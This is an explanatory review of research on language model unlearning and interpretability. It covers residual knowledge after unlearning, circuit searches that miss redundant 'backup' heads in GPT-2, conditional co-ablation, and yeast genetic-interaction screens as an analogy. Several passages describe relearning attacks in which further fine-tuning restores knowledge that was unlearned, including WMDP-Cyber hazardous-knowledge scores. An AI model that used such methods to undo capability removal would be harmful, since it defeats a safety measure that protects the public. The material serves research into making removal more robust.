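*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026), a study of residual knowledge, uses the word "redundant" in a way that can confuse readers. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych trained simple linear classifiers on the residual streams of unlearned models. After every major unlearning method they tried, the classifiers could still identify which texts had belonged to the forget set.

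To work out how much of this information the original model had also contained, Goel and colleagues compared the two models' activity on the same texts:

*I*(*Y*; *B*) = information only in *B* + shared information

*I*(*Y*; *U*) = information only in *U* + shared information

Suppose that before unlearning, the activity in a model's final hidden layer carries 0.9 bits of information about whether a text belonged to the forget set. After unlearning, the activity carries 0.7 bits, all of which it also carried before. Unlearning then removed 0.2 bits and left 0.7.

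Goel and colleagues call the information that two models have in common redundant information, whereas a backup pathway is a second route within one model. A network with a single pathway and an effective mask could have plenty of redundant information, while one whose ten backup pathways had all been destroyed might have none.

The measure is still useful for auditing, because models with more shared information were more vulnerable to attempts to reconstruct the forgotten data. But it cannot be used to count pathways. It also concerns information about whether a text belonged to the forget set, which a model could represent without being able to state the fact in the text.

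### Unlearning that follows the wording

The same fact can be asked for in many ways, and unlearning often covers only some of them. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) measured the probability that Llama-3-8B gave to correct answers about famous people. Refusal training on question-and-answer pairs reduced this probability by 58% for direct questions, 34% for fill-in-the-blank questions and 5% for multiple choice.

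Gradient ascent on ordinary prose carried over better, with a 49% reduction for fill-in-the-blank questions but only 20% for multiple choice. To explain the gap, Ye and colleagues suggest that training may make "1947" less probable in text about the novelist Stephen King, who was born that year, without making the letter "A" less probable when option A is 1947.

These results could come from redundancy if the model used one pathway for direct questions and another for multiple choice. But a single pathway with a suppressor that reacts only to direct questions would produce the same scores. Ye and colleagues measured only outputs in this comparison, so their results can't show which explanation is correct.

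Wording also affects which training brings knowledge back. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made Llama-2-7B forget facts about invented authors, then tested whether it could still give their full names. One set of training examples asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another set used the same style as the test questions to ask for the full names of different authors. The researchers measured each set's similarity to the test questions by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, scaled from 0 to 1. The name questions scored 0.45, and the questions about the same authors scored 0.23.

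After 50 steps of gradient ascent made the model forget some authors' names, training it on other details about those authors recovered no names, even after many steps. Training it on different authors' names recovered forgotten names after a few updates. Since those examples did not contain the forgotten names, the weights must still have held them.

This suggests that unlearning disabled the model's general way of answering that type of question, and that training on similar questions restored it. A weak surviving copy of each author's details seems a less likely explanation, because training on other facts about the same author would probably have strengthened such a copy more.

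Yoon and colleagues also found a flaw in an earlier benchmark, BLUR, which had concluded that related subject matter drives recovery. Its training sets differed in size, so some models received more updates than others. When the number of updates was equal, related material lost most of its advantage. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored the knowledge about as well as text about the character. Rewriting the forget questions in varied sentence structures before unlearning made later recovery much weaker.

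### Dominant directions and shared concepts

A layer's activity on a given text is a list of thousands of numbers, but a few directions account for most of the variation between texts. Xiao and colleagues call these the dominant components. They found that gradient ascent changed Llama-3.1-8B mostly along these directions and barely along the minor components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along dominant components, but much less of the change along minor ones.

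Their simplified theory gives the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction *k* as approximately

1 − exp(−*c*σₖ²*T*)

where σₖ² is the variance of the activity along that direction, *T* is the number of training steps and *c* is a constant. Suppose one direction has a hundred times the variance of another. By the time training has reversed 90% of the change along the high-variance direction, it has reversed only about 2% along the other.

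If this were the whole explanation, an unlearning method that ignored the dominant components should resist relearning. Xiao and colleagues built such a method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), but it helped little by itself. They also combined it with CIR, Sondej and Yang's method, which removes common patterns from the activity and the training signal before computing each change to the weights.

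| Method on WMDP-Cyber | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The large improvement from CIR fits Sondej and Yang's explanation that crude unlearning breaks concepts that many facts share. Unlearning could make "Paris" a less likely ending for "The capital of France is" by removing the fact or by removing the meaning of "capital". Sondej and Yang calculated that an ordinary update against the Paris fact also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly. An attacker who later trains the model on other facts repairs the shared concepts, which makes the original fact usable again.

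Researchers tested this with 50 unlearning runs, each followed by training on different facts from the same field. This training did not reverse any forgetting that a run achieved before general performance had worsened by 0.1%, but it usually reversed forgetting beyond that point.

The result is evidence against backups being the usual cause of recovery. Changes that barely disturbed the rest of the model lasted, though they would not obviously destroy more copies of a fact than crude changes would. However, the evidence comes from one model and one kind of relearning test, and other training might still restore the fact through a backup. Sondej and Yang also cite earlier work in which models that had lost the neurons for a concept quickly relearned it by reusing neurons with similar meanings. Those neurons are much closer to a backup pathway, although they needed training before they took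 over.

### Facts learned in several wordings

If redundancy explains why unlearning fails, a fact that the model learned in several ways should be harder to remove. Researchers can test this without looking inside the network. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) did so in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, using facts about invented people. Their Eval-DU+ collection has 862 facts about 100 people and their families, and TOFU+ has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 authors. Because the people do not exist, the researchers controlled every sentence that taught the models about them.

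Wu and colleagues taught the models each fact in either one wording or three, varying the number separately for the facts they would remove and the facts they would keep. They then unlearned with gradient ascent or with a task vector, a method that trains a copy of the model heavily on the facts to be removed and moves the original's weights in the opposite direction. They scored selectivity by comparing how quickly the model lost each group of facts as they increased the strength of unlearning. A score of 0.5 means the model lost both groups at the same rate, and a higher score means the unlearning was more selective.

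The table averages the published scores for Llama2-7B and Gemma2-2B on Eval-DU+, and for Llama2-7B on TOFU+, over four versions of the unlearning procedure.

| | Removed facts had one wording | Removed facts had three wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Kept facts had one wording | 0.613 | 0.578 |
| Kept facts had three wordings | 0.655 | 0.648 |

Adding wordings for the removed facts lowered the score by 0.035 when each kept fact had one wording, as expected from redundancy, but by less than 0.01 when each kept fact had three. Giving every fact three wordings made unlearning more selective than giving every fact one.

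If each wording had created a separate copy, the copies should have been about equally hard to remove regardless of what happened to the other facts. Instead, most of the effect seems to depend on how thoroughly the model learned the unwanted facts compared with the rest. Three wordings also meant three times as many training examples, so the extra training could explain the result without any copies. Averaging across models obscures a difference between them. In Gemma2-2B, extra wordings made the unwanted facts harder to remove in three of the four comparisons, even when the kept facts also had three wordings.

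How the facts were mixed mattered more. When Llama2-7B learned each person's facts from paragraphs that combined them, gradient ascent against individual facts scored 0.50 on Eval-DU+, so it could not separate the unwanted facts from the others at all. The score was 0.63 when each fact had its own text, and 0.61 when the facts shared a paragraph but each had its own sentence. All three conditions used three versions of the text, so the number of wordings cannot explain the gap.

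Wu and colleagues measured how hard facts were to remove, but not whether the facts returned later. They also did not look for copies of the facts inside the models, so the experiment tests redundancy only through one of its likely causes.

### Circuits that predict difficulty

Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, did look inside. They estimated which connections between components mattered most to each prediction, and treated those connections as the prediction's circuit. Next they found the facts that were easiest and hardest to unlearn in trial runs, extracted a reference circuit for each group, and gave every fact a difficulty score:

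difficulty = (1 − *s*ₑ) / [(1 − *s*ₑ) + (1 − *s*ₕ)]

Here *s*ₑ is the similarity of the fact's circuit to the easy reference circuit, and *s*ₕ is its similarity to the hard one. A fact with similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 would score 0.25, which makes it fairly easy.

The scores predicted how well unlearning worked. On TOFU, the original collection of facts about invented authors, unlearning effectiveness averaged 57.8 points on the standard forget set, 43.7 on a set that Cheng and colleagues chose for high difficulty, and 61.1 on a set they chose for low difficulty. The circuits of the hard facts lay deeper in the network and had more connections close to the output. Cheng and colleagues also counted how often each connection appeared across many facts, and found that the easy facts reused a small number of connections heavily, while the hard facts used a wider range.

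This spread shows that the connections vary between facts, but it cannot show how many pathways each fact has. Cheng and colleagues consider it consistent with "redundant and entangled representations", but it is also consistent with no redundancy. If each of ten facts depended on a single pathway of its own, few connections would appear twice and the count would be spread out. If all ten shared the same primary pathway and the same backup, the count would be concentrated even though every fact had a backup.

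To tell these apart, a researcher would have to remove the main pathway for a fact that is hard to unlearn and see whether the model still gave the answer. Cheng and colleagues did not perform such ablations. Their difficulty score also disagrees with a measure that estimates difficulty by making small changes to the weights, with a correlation of −0.27 across the TOFU facts.

### Grokked and pruned networks

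Some networks first memorise their training examples and, after much longer training, suddenly become good at new ones, which researchers call grokking. Earlier studies found that grokked networks tend to be more modular, with separate groups of parts for separate jobs. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, compared image classifiers before and after grokking.

In one test, researchers tried to make a network forget 15% of its training images from two categories by adding noise to the weights most important for those images. Before grokking, the network's accuracy on the forgotten images fell only from 86.3% to 83.6%. After grokking, it fell from 100% to 80.4%, about the same as the network's accuracy on images it had never seen. Its accuracy on the images it was supposed to keep barely changed.

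Liang and Li attribute the improvement to less overlap between the forgotten and retained images. In a simple network before grokking, training on either group would have changed the weights in almost the same direction (a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical). After grokking, the similarity was 0.52.

A language model gave similar but weaker evidence. Phi-1.5 did not grok as a whole, so Liang and Li compared facts it learned early in training with facts it learned late. After gradient ascent, a measure of how easily the text could be extracted fell from 0.597 to 0.344 for the early facts, but only to 0.518 for the late ones. Facts that a model learns early may simply be easier in general, which could also explain the difference.

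Low overlap between different facts does not mean that each fact has only one pathway. A network could devote two separate modules to the same fact and use neither for anything else, which would make it both modular and redundant. Liang and Li's results are good evidence that entanglement hinders unlearning, but Liang and Li do not measure backups.

Entanglement can defeat pruning as well. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two families of logic puzzles, then pruned as many neurons as they could while keeping the skill for one family recoverable. Often, a little further training also recovered part of the other skill. The training was too short to teach that skill from scratch, so some of the original machinery must have survived. The amount of recovery varied with the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning removed the other skill robustly.

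Before pruning some of the networks, Michaud and colleagues trained them on the wanted task with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero. They could then prune more heavily, and in the example they show, the unwanted skill no longer returned. The skill had probably survived ordinary pruning because it shared neurons with the wanted one, not because it had a spare pathway.

### How much redundancy explains

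Redundancy may contribute to recovery after training-based unlearning, but this is unproven. The evidence is better for masking, because reducing suppression directly reduced recovery, and for damage to shared concepts, because avoiding that damage made forgetting last.

None of these studies traced which components carried an answer after it returned, which would be the most direct way to tell whether a backup was responsible. Researchers could identify the primary pathway in the original model, unlearn the ability, let it return through training, and then ablate the same pathway. If the ability disappeared again, training had probably restored the original route, but if it survived, a backup was carrying it. They would also need to ablate the pathway in the original model to see how much of the ability the backup could already provide.

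Redundancy may matter more for dangerous capabilities than these experiments suggest. Much of the evidence concerns isolated facts about invented people, which the models learned during brief extra training. A model trained on thousands of papers about a subject could have many routes to the same answer, and it may be able to infer a missing fact from others.

Masking can also hide backup pathways. If the primary pathway is still intact, further training can restore the answer without using a backup, so relearning tests on today's methods may rarely reveal one. Backups would become visible only if a method destroyed the primary pathway. The combination of MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU may come closer to destroying it, since relearning raised its score by only 5.7 points, but nobody has shown whether those points came from a backup or from what was left of the primary pathway.

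## Why testing one part at a time misses backups

Suppose a network can produce an answer through either component A or component B alone. If a researcher ablates only one of them, the other still supplies the answer, so removing the answer requires ablating both. A search that ablates one component at a time, restoring each before testing the next, will find no effect for A or B. Both will look as dispensable as components that have nothing to do with the task.

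Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built a one-layer transformer that works this way. It has two attention heads that each output 1 when on. The next step adds the outputs to get *x*, then computes 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. This caps the sum at 1, so the result is 1 whether one head or both are on, and 0 when both are off.

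Neither head changes its output when the other is removed, so this is passive redundancy, not self-repair. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls it overdetermination, where an effect has several causes that are each sufficient. Preemption is a related case in which a backup affects the output only once the primary cause is gone. It may be easier to detect, because a researcher can ablate the components already known to matter and check whether others begin affecting the output.

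### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues describe a circuit as a combination of three kinds of logic gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them. Their small transformer can imitate each gate with a different formula.

| Gate | Formula | Both heads on | One head on | Neither on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(*x* − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
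| ADDER (heads output 1 and 1.5) | ReLU(*x*) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

Researchers can test a gate by noising or denoising its components. Noising starts with a normal run and replaces one component's activity with zero or with its activity on an altered input. Denoising starts with a run on the altered input and restores one component's normal activity. Noising one head of an OR gate doesn't change the output, but denoising one head changes it from 0 to 1. For an AND gate, noising one head changes the output and denoising one head does not. Researchers can find the inputs to an ADDER gate with either intervention.

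Most automated searches for circuits use noising, and Chen and colleagues show that they find OR gates only in part:

- **Greedy search** tries removing each connection and permanently deletes it if the output hardly changes. In an OR gate with two inputs, it deletes the first one it tries. The other then becomes essential, so the search keeps it. Reversing the order reverses the result.
- **Mask training** gives every connection an adjustable on-off setting, then trains the settings to preserve the output with as few connections as possible. It also keeps one input, and the starting values determine which.
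- **Linear estimation** uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection while all the others stay on. It finds neither input.

Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit that perfectly reproduces a model's behaviour contains every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. Eliminating the behaviour requires deleting every input to the OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND gate. So a developer who deletes a circuit published as an explanation of the behaviour may leave a working route through every OR gate.

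Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks, including the Mary-and-John task. Removing circuits found by noising and denoising together did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. The gap was largest for linear estimation, as the theory predicts. In the Mary-and-John circuits, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while the AND gates joined heads with different functions.

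The proofs assume that each gate feeds directly into the output, but a backup with more than one part can break this assumption. Suppose a model can answer through A alone, or through B₁ and B₂ together. Noising misses B₁ because ablating it in a normal run has no effect while A still works. Denoising also misses it, because restoring B₁ in a run where all three are off has no effect while B₂ is still off.

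Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much the results of the two interventions differ. They applied both to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, using 1,000 pairs of Mary-and-John prompts. Restoring one of the main name movers to a run on an altered prompt raised the right name's lead by 2.575 logits. Replacing the same head's activity in a normal run lowered the lead by only 0.294. The difference, −2.281, is an interaction between the head and the rest of the model.

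Denoising ranked the four backup heads that behave like name movers between 4th and 12th in importance, while noising ranked them between 15th and 128th. But denoising missed heads that work only in combination with others. Noising ranked all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, and denoising ranked only one of them that high.

A high rank under denoising also doesn't show that a head takes over when the name movers fail. Three of the four highly ranked backups had almost the same effect whether the name movers were on or off. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, the effect of another backup, which had looked minor in the intact model, grew from 0.05 logits to 0.31. Yet another backup went from lowering the right name's lead by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. To find these changes, they had to measure the heads again with the name movers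 off.

### A dormant backup can look irrelevant

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a fully dormant backup can match an irrelevant component on every standard measurement of the intact model. The proof uses a model whose logits are

*z* = *z*₀ + [*q* + (1 − *q*)*a*] · *w*

where *w* is a change to the logits that favours the right answer and *z*₀ is everything else. The primary pathway sets *q*, which is 1 when the pathway is present and 0 when it is gone. The backup's activity is *a*, which is 1 normally and 0 when the backup is ablated. The model also contains an irrelevant component whose activity is 1 and which does not appear in the formula.

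While the primary pathway is present, *q* is 1 and the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of *a*, so ablating the backup does not change the logits. The derivative of the logits with respect to *a* is (1 − *q*)*w*, which is zero, so the gradient does not reveal the backup either. The irrelevant component has the same activity and the same zero derivative, and ablating it also has no effect. Any score that uses only these measurements must therefore give the two components the same value.

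Removing the primary pathway sets *q* to 0, so the bracket becomes *a*. The backup now supplies all of *w*, so the output doesn't change. Ablating the backup as well removes the answer, while ablating the irrelevant component still has no effect on the output.

This proof covers only measurements of one component at a time in the intact model. Other evidence, such as a backup's weights or how its activity varies with that of the primary components, might still reveal it. For example, the weight-based measure in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* had rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 with the strength of the links between components. Denoising could also find the backup in the proof because it measures the backup while the primary pathway is off, but it would miss a backup with two parts like B₁ and B₂.

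### Patching and ablation measure different things

Researchers sometimes find that patching a component changes a model's answer but ablating it does not. Self-repair would explain this pattern, but *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that it can also appear when no component compensates for the ablated one.

Suppose a network chooses between two options according to whether a score is positive or negative. The correct score is positive for input *x*_A and negative for input *x*_B. A component has output level α(*x*) on input *x*, and β is the strength of its effect on the score. On input *x*_B, a researcher can patch in the component's output from *x*_A or ablate it:

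change from patching = β[α(*x*_A) − α(*x*_B)]

change from ablation = −βα(*x*_B)

Patching measures a contrast between two inputs, while ablation measures the component's absolute level on one of them. Neither number limits the other.

In Khemais's example, β is 1, the component's level is 1 on *x*_A and −0.5 on *x*_B, and the score on *x*_B is −1. Patching adds 1.5 to the score, raising it to 0.5, which flips the decision. Ablation adds only 0.5, raising it to −0.5, which doesn't change the decision. If the network has two or more such components, patching any one of them flips the decision, but ablating any one does not.

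No component in this example changes its output when another is ablated. Ablating a component changes the score by exactly that component's direct effect, so self-repair is zero by Rushing and Nanda's definition. Comparing the ablation's effect with this direct effect would avoid the mistake, but comparing it with the patch's effect might not.

The scale in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, which runs from a component's normal value to its value on the contrasting input, offers another way to see the disagreement. Patching moves the component the full distance, while zero ablation moves it only to zero. In Khemais's example, that is a third of the distance from −0.5 to 1, so zero ablation has a third of the effect. In real models the distance to zero varies from prompt to prompt, so the same ablation can be a mild disturbance on one prompt and a severe one on another, without the researcher choosing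 how severe it is.

Khemais found a similar disagreement in a small transformer that looks up values in a list. The questions come in two formats, showing either the real key or a disguised version. Patching the output of the first MLP layer between formats flipped the answer in 85% of cases. After Khemais removed the relevant directions from that layer's weights, the network still answered 57% of questions correctly in the format tested. The damage was serious, but much less than the patching result alone would have led us to expect.

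The formulas assume that removing one component leaves the others' contributions unchanged. Across 39 ablations in five of these small networks, the formulas' predictions became less accurate as the interaction between components grew. In one network, removing part of one head made the model misread the plain format on 93% of questions, while it still answered 96% of the disguised ones correctly. Removing part of an MLP layer as well reversed this, so that the model answered 99.7% of the plain questions correctly and misread 97.7% of the disguised ones. A search that tested only single components would have listed the head as necessary for the plain format.

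### Conditional co-ablation

If a backup matters only when the primary pathway is gone, the obvious remedy is to remove the primary pathway and test everything else again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* turns this into a method:

1. Choose a primary set of components to remove.
2. In the intact model, ablate each remaining component alone and measure the effect on the logits.
3. Ablate the whole primary set, and record the resulting logits as a new baseline.
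4. With the primary set still off, ablate each remaining component again and measure its effect against the new baseline.
5. Subtract each component's effect in step 2 from its effect in step 4, and rank the components by how much their effect grew.

The method measures the size of an effect as the variance of the logit changes across all tokens, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged and counts as zero. In the model from the proof, the irrelevant component scores zero and the backup scores above zero. The method needs about two runs per component, regardless of the size of the primary set.

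The researchers tested it on GPT-2 small's name circuit. They removed the three name movers and checked where the eight known backups ranked among the remaining 141 heads. They scored each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen known backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that is not a known backup. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| How the heads were ranked | ROC-AUC |
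|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating each head with the name movers off | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect after removing the name movers | 0.941 |
| Growth in effect after removing a matched wrong set | 0.40 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the intact model with the model after the removal. The best gradient-based score rose from 0.665 to 0.938 when the researchers used how much it grew after the removal instead of its value in the intact model.

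To get the matched wrong sets, the researchers searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage they caused, the size of the change in the output and their depth in the network. Removing these sets gave rankings slightly worse than chance, so the method depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal causes. The method also works with an incomplete primary set, since removing only one name mover still scored 0.94. Including the wrong heads is more harmful, as adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.74.

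A ranking with a high ROC-AUC can still have many errors at the top, where a developer would look first. Only four of the top eight heads were known backups, and the top 20 included six of the eight known backups. Some of the other high-ranked heads may be unlabelled backups.

The labels favour this kind of method because researchers originally found the eight backups by removing the name movers. The paper therefore also uses a second list, compiled without removing anything. It contains heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. Three of the five heads on this list were already known as backups. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on the list, and ordinary single ablation scored 0.444.

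Some methods did about as well without any ablation. Ranking heads by how closely their activity varied with that of the name movers scored 0.93 on the original eight. Ranking them by their attention to the right name scored 0.96, but this method requires knowing in advance what a name mover attends to.

### What the recovered heads do

A good ranking does not prove that the top heads help the damaged model, so the researchers ablated the name movers and froze the top eight heads at their normal outputs. Freezing these heads lowered the right name's lead by a further 0.90 logits. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation between trials.

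However, we can't tell which heads are backups from the size of this loss. Freezing the eight known backups caused a loss of only 0.57 logits, while freezing the eight heads with the highest gradient-based scores caused a loss of 1.36, even though none of them was a known backup. Freezing a head can hurt the damaged model's performance because the head does some other part of the task.

Removing heads altogether gave a similar result. Without the three name movers and the eight known backups, GPT-2 small still preferred the right name in 71% of sentences. The figure was 78% when the eight heads chosen by conditional co-ablation were removed instead of the known backups. Removing the name movers and the eight heads with the highest gradient-based scores lowered it to 18%, but changed the model's predictions on unrelated text more than three times as much as removing the co-ablation heads did.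 Finding the backups for one step of a task is therefore different from finding the best set of heads to remove, and removing every known backup may not eliminate the ability.

Only the name circuit in the study has known backups to check against, and the evidence from broader tests is weaker. The researchers removed four groups of heads, including the name movers, one group at a time, and tested each removal on three kinds of prompt. They compared each remaining head's score with the extra damage from freezing it. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.123. For duplicate-token heads it was 0.030, which would be almost useless for choosing what to remove.

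A further test used the copying skill in eight other models, including versions of Pythia, Llama and Qwen. The researchers removed each model's four strongest induction heads and ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. This did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models. But choosing the ten by ordinary single ablation did more damage than conditional co-ablation in three models, and the best gradient-based method did slightly more damage than conditional co-ablation on average.

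The method also requires knowing the primary components in advance. Researchers could identify the name movers by measuring each head's direct effect from the residual stream, even though removing all three did little harm. The main components of a dangerous capability might be harder to find this way. If they act early and affect the answer only through later components, their direct effects could be small.

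### Three interchangeable paths

Conditional co-ablation can fail even with a correct starting point. Suppose a network can produce an answer through A, B or C, and any one of them is enough. A researcher who already knows about A removes it, then tests B and C one at a time. Each looks unnecessary because the other still produces the answer.

| Already removed | Ablate B | Ablate C | Ablate B and C |
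|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| A | No effect | No effect | Answer lost |

Removing either B or C alone has no effect, before or after A is removed, so each scores zero, the same as an irrelevant component. The score includes every interaction between a candidate and the removed set, but here the loss comes from an interaction among all three components, and only A is in the removed set.

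Repeating the method in rounds doesn't solve the problem, because the first round gives no reason to add B to the removed set rather than any of the irrelevant components. If the researcher did add B, C would become essential and the next round could detect it.

The result changes if the paths are unequal. Suppose A and B each contribute 1, C contributes 0.4, and the network caps the total at 1. Removing any one of them still has no effect. But once A is gone, ablating B lowers the output from 1 to 0.4, while ablating C has no effect. The researcher finds B in the first round, removes it, and finds C in the next.

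GPT-2's name circuit resembles this easier case. Once the name movers were ablated, ablating one known backup lowered the correct name's lead by about 0.10 logits on average, so the other backups did not fully compensate for its loss. The success of conditional co-ablation on this circuit is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on backups that can fully replace one another.

A theoretical result described in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives some reason to expect such backups. The result is that when training data has a hierarchical structure, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, favours symmetric solutions that spread predictive power over several components, so that others can compensate for the loss of one. It is not known whether dangerous capabilities in large models have this structure.

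Researchers can also search for a whole replacement circuit instead of scoring components separately. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tried this for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. In each of four models, the researchers removed the smallest circuit that met their standard for reproducing the model's behaviour, then ran the same search on the remaining connections. The second search found almost nothing, which is evidence against a strong, compact backup in those models. However, the researchers note that the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections, or one that works on different data.

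Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only a full search over combinations, or a recursive search, is guaranteed to account for interactions. In the example with three equal paths, the missing test is to ablate B and C together while A is off. A researcher who did not know which components were B and C would have to try pairs. Removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small leaves 141 heads, which make 9,870 pairs.

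## How geneticists screen pairs of genes

Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes, which make about 18 million pairs, and geneticists have tested most of these pairs. A search through pairs of GPT-2 small's heads would require far fewer tests. To test so many pairs, the geneticists needed a rule for predicting how well a cell would grow after losing two unrelated genes, and a way to breed and measure millions of strains.

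### The score for a pair

Let *f* be a strain's fitness relative to normal cells, so that 1 means normal growth and 0 means death. Suppose losing gene *i* slows growth to 80% of normal, and losing gene *j* slows it to 50%. If the two genes have nothing to do with each other, a double mutant, which has lost both, should grow at 50% of 80%, or 40% of the normal rate. Usaj, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *TheCellMap.org*, describe this multiplicative expectation as the usual one for yeast. The score for the pair is the difference between the observed fitness and the expected fitness:

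ε = *f*(*ij*) − *f*(*i*)*f*(*j*)

These invented figures show how the score behaves:

| Pair | *f*(*i*) | *f*(*j*) | Expected | Observed | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated genes | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Backups for each other | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.10 | −0.85 |
| Same pathway | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 | +0.21 |

In the backup pair, either gene can do the job, so losing one does little harm and losing both is nearly fatal. In the same-pathway pair, both genes make parts of one protein complex, a group of proteins that works as a unit. Losing either part stops the complex from working, so losing the other as well does no further harm. The double mutant grows no better than either single mutant, but it grows better than the multiplicative rule predicts, so its score is positive.

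Two genes in the same pathway can have an ε of 0. This happens when the cell dies without the pathway, because each single loss is already fatal and the expected and observed fitness are both 0. The AND gate in Chen and colleagues' small transformer also has an ε of 0, while their OR gate has an ε of −1.

To study essential genes, which a cell can't live without, geneticists weaken them instead of deleting them, and this can reverse the sign of the interaction. In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016) looked at interactions inside protein complexes. Of 97 complexes made mostly of nonessential genes, 20 had an excess of positive interactions among their members and 5 had an excess of negative ones. Of 44 made mostly of essential genes, 35 had an excess of negative interactions and none had an excess of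 positive ones. A cell can often tolerate one weakened part in an essential complex but not two. The same could happen in a neural network if an ablation only weakens a component. Two steps of a single pathway might then produce a negative score and look like backups.

A positive score is also weak evidence that two genes share a pathway. About three-quarters of the positive interactions that Costanzo and colleagues mapped were between genes that work in different compartments of the cell. Some of these interactions probably have an indirect cause. For example, a mutation that delays cell division can hide the slow growth that a second mutation would otherwise cause.

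The multiplicative rule gives nearly the same prediction as adding the losses when one loss is small. For Wang's joint removal of 25 heads from GPT-2 small, multiplication predicts that 84.9% of the copying improvement should remain, and addition predicts 84.6%. In fact, 27.1% remained, so ε is about −0.58 under either rule. The choice matters more when both losses are large. If each removal leaves half of an ability, multiplication predicts that a quarter will remain after both, while addition predicts that nothing will.

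### Breeding double mutants

Geneticists make most of their yeast double mutants with a method called the synthetic genetic array. It works because yeast cells can live with either one or two sets of genes, and can mate.

1. Delete gene A in a query strain, and put a gene for resistance to a drug in its place.
2. Lay out an array of other strains on a plate of nutrient jelly. Each lacks a different gene and has resistance to a second drug.
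3. Press the query strain onto every colony in the array so that the cells mate. The offspring have two sets of genes, with one working copy of A and one working copy of the array strain's missing gene.
4. Move the colonies to a plate with both drugs, which kills any cells that have not mated.
5. Starve the survivors of carbon and nitrogen, so that they form spores with a single set of genes. If the two deletions are on different chromosomes, about a quarter of the spores inherit both.
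6. Grow the spores on plates that kill cells with two sets of genes, then add both drugs again. Only double mutants survive.
7. Photograph the plates and measure the colonies.

A robot copies the yeast from plate to plate, but the biological steps are slow. In *Adaptation of the yeast gene knockout collection is near-perfectly predicted by fitness*, the starvation step alone took 14 days.

For essential genes, the array contains temperature-sensitive strains, whose altered gene works at low temperatures but fails at high ones. Costanzo and colleagues grew these at 26°C, warm enough to weaken the gene without killing the cell. They crossed their main array of 3,827 strains, each with a nonessential gene deleted, with 3,283 query strains of the same kind and 869 temperature-sensitive ones.

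### From colony size to fitness

The size of a colony depends on more than its genes. Costanzo and colleagues model it as

*C* = *f* × *t* × *s* × *e*

where *C* is colony size, *f* is fitness, *t* is the time the plate spent growing, *s* combines all the systematic effects of position and handling, and *e* is random noise. To recover *f*, they have to estimate the rest.

These effects can be large. *Balony*, a paper on software for analysing such plates, describes a test with 1,536 colonies of the same normal strain on each of eight plates. All should have grown equally, but those at the edges and corners grew faster because they had fewer neighbours competing for food. The average colony covered 138 pixels. A corner colony's area varied by as much as 92 pixels from plate to plate, while colonies in the centre varied by only 17.

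*SGAtools* (Wagih, Usaj and colleagues, 2013) describes three standard corrections. The first rescales every plate to the same median colony size, which assumes that most pairs of genes don't interact. The second adjusts each row and column, and the third smooths out differences between regions of a plate, such as those from uneven jelly.

Some errors have to be filtered out instead. If two genes are close together on a chromosome, few spores inherit both deletions, so the colony starts with few cells and stays small. The pair can then look synthetic lethal even if the double mutant is healthy. When a colony dies, its neighbours get its share of the food and grow larger, so a real negative interaction can make the pairs next to it wrongly appear to interact positively.

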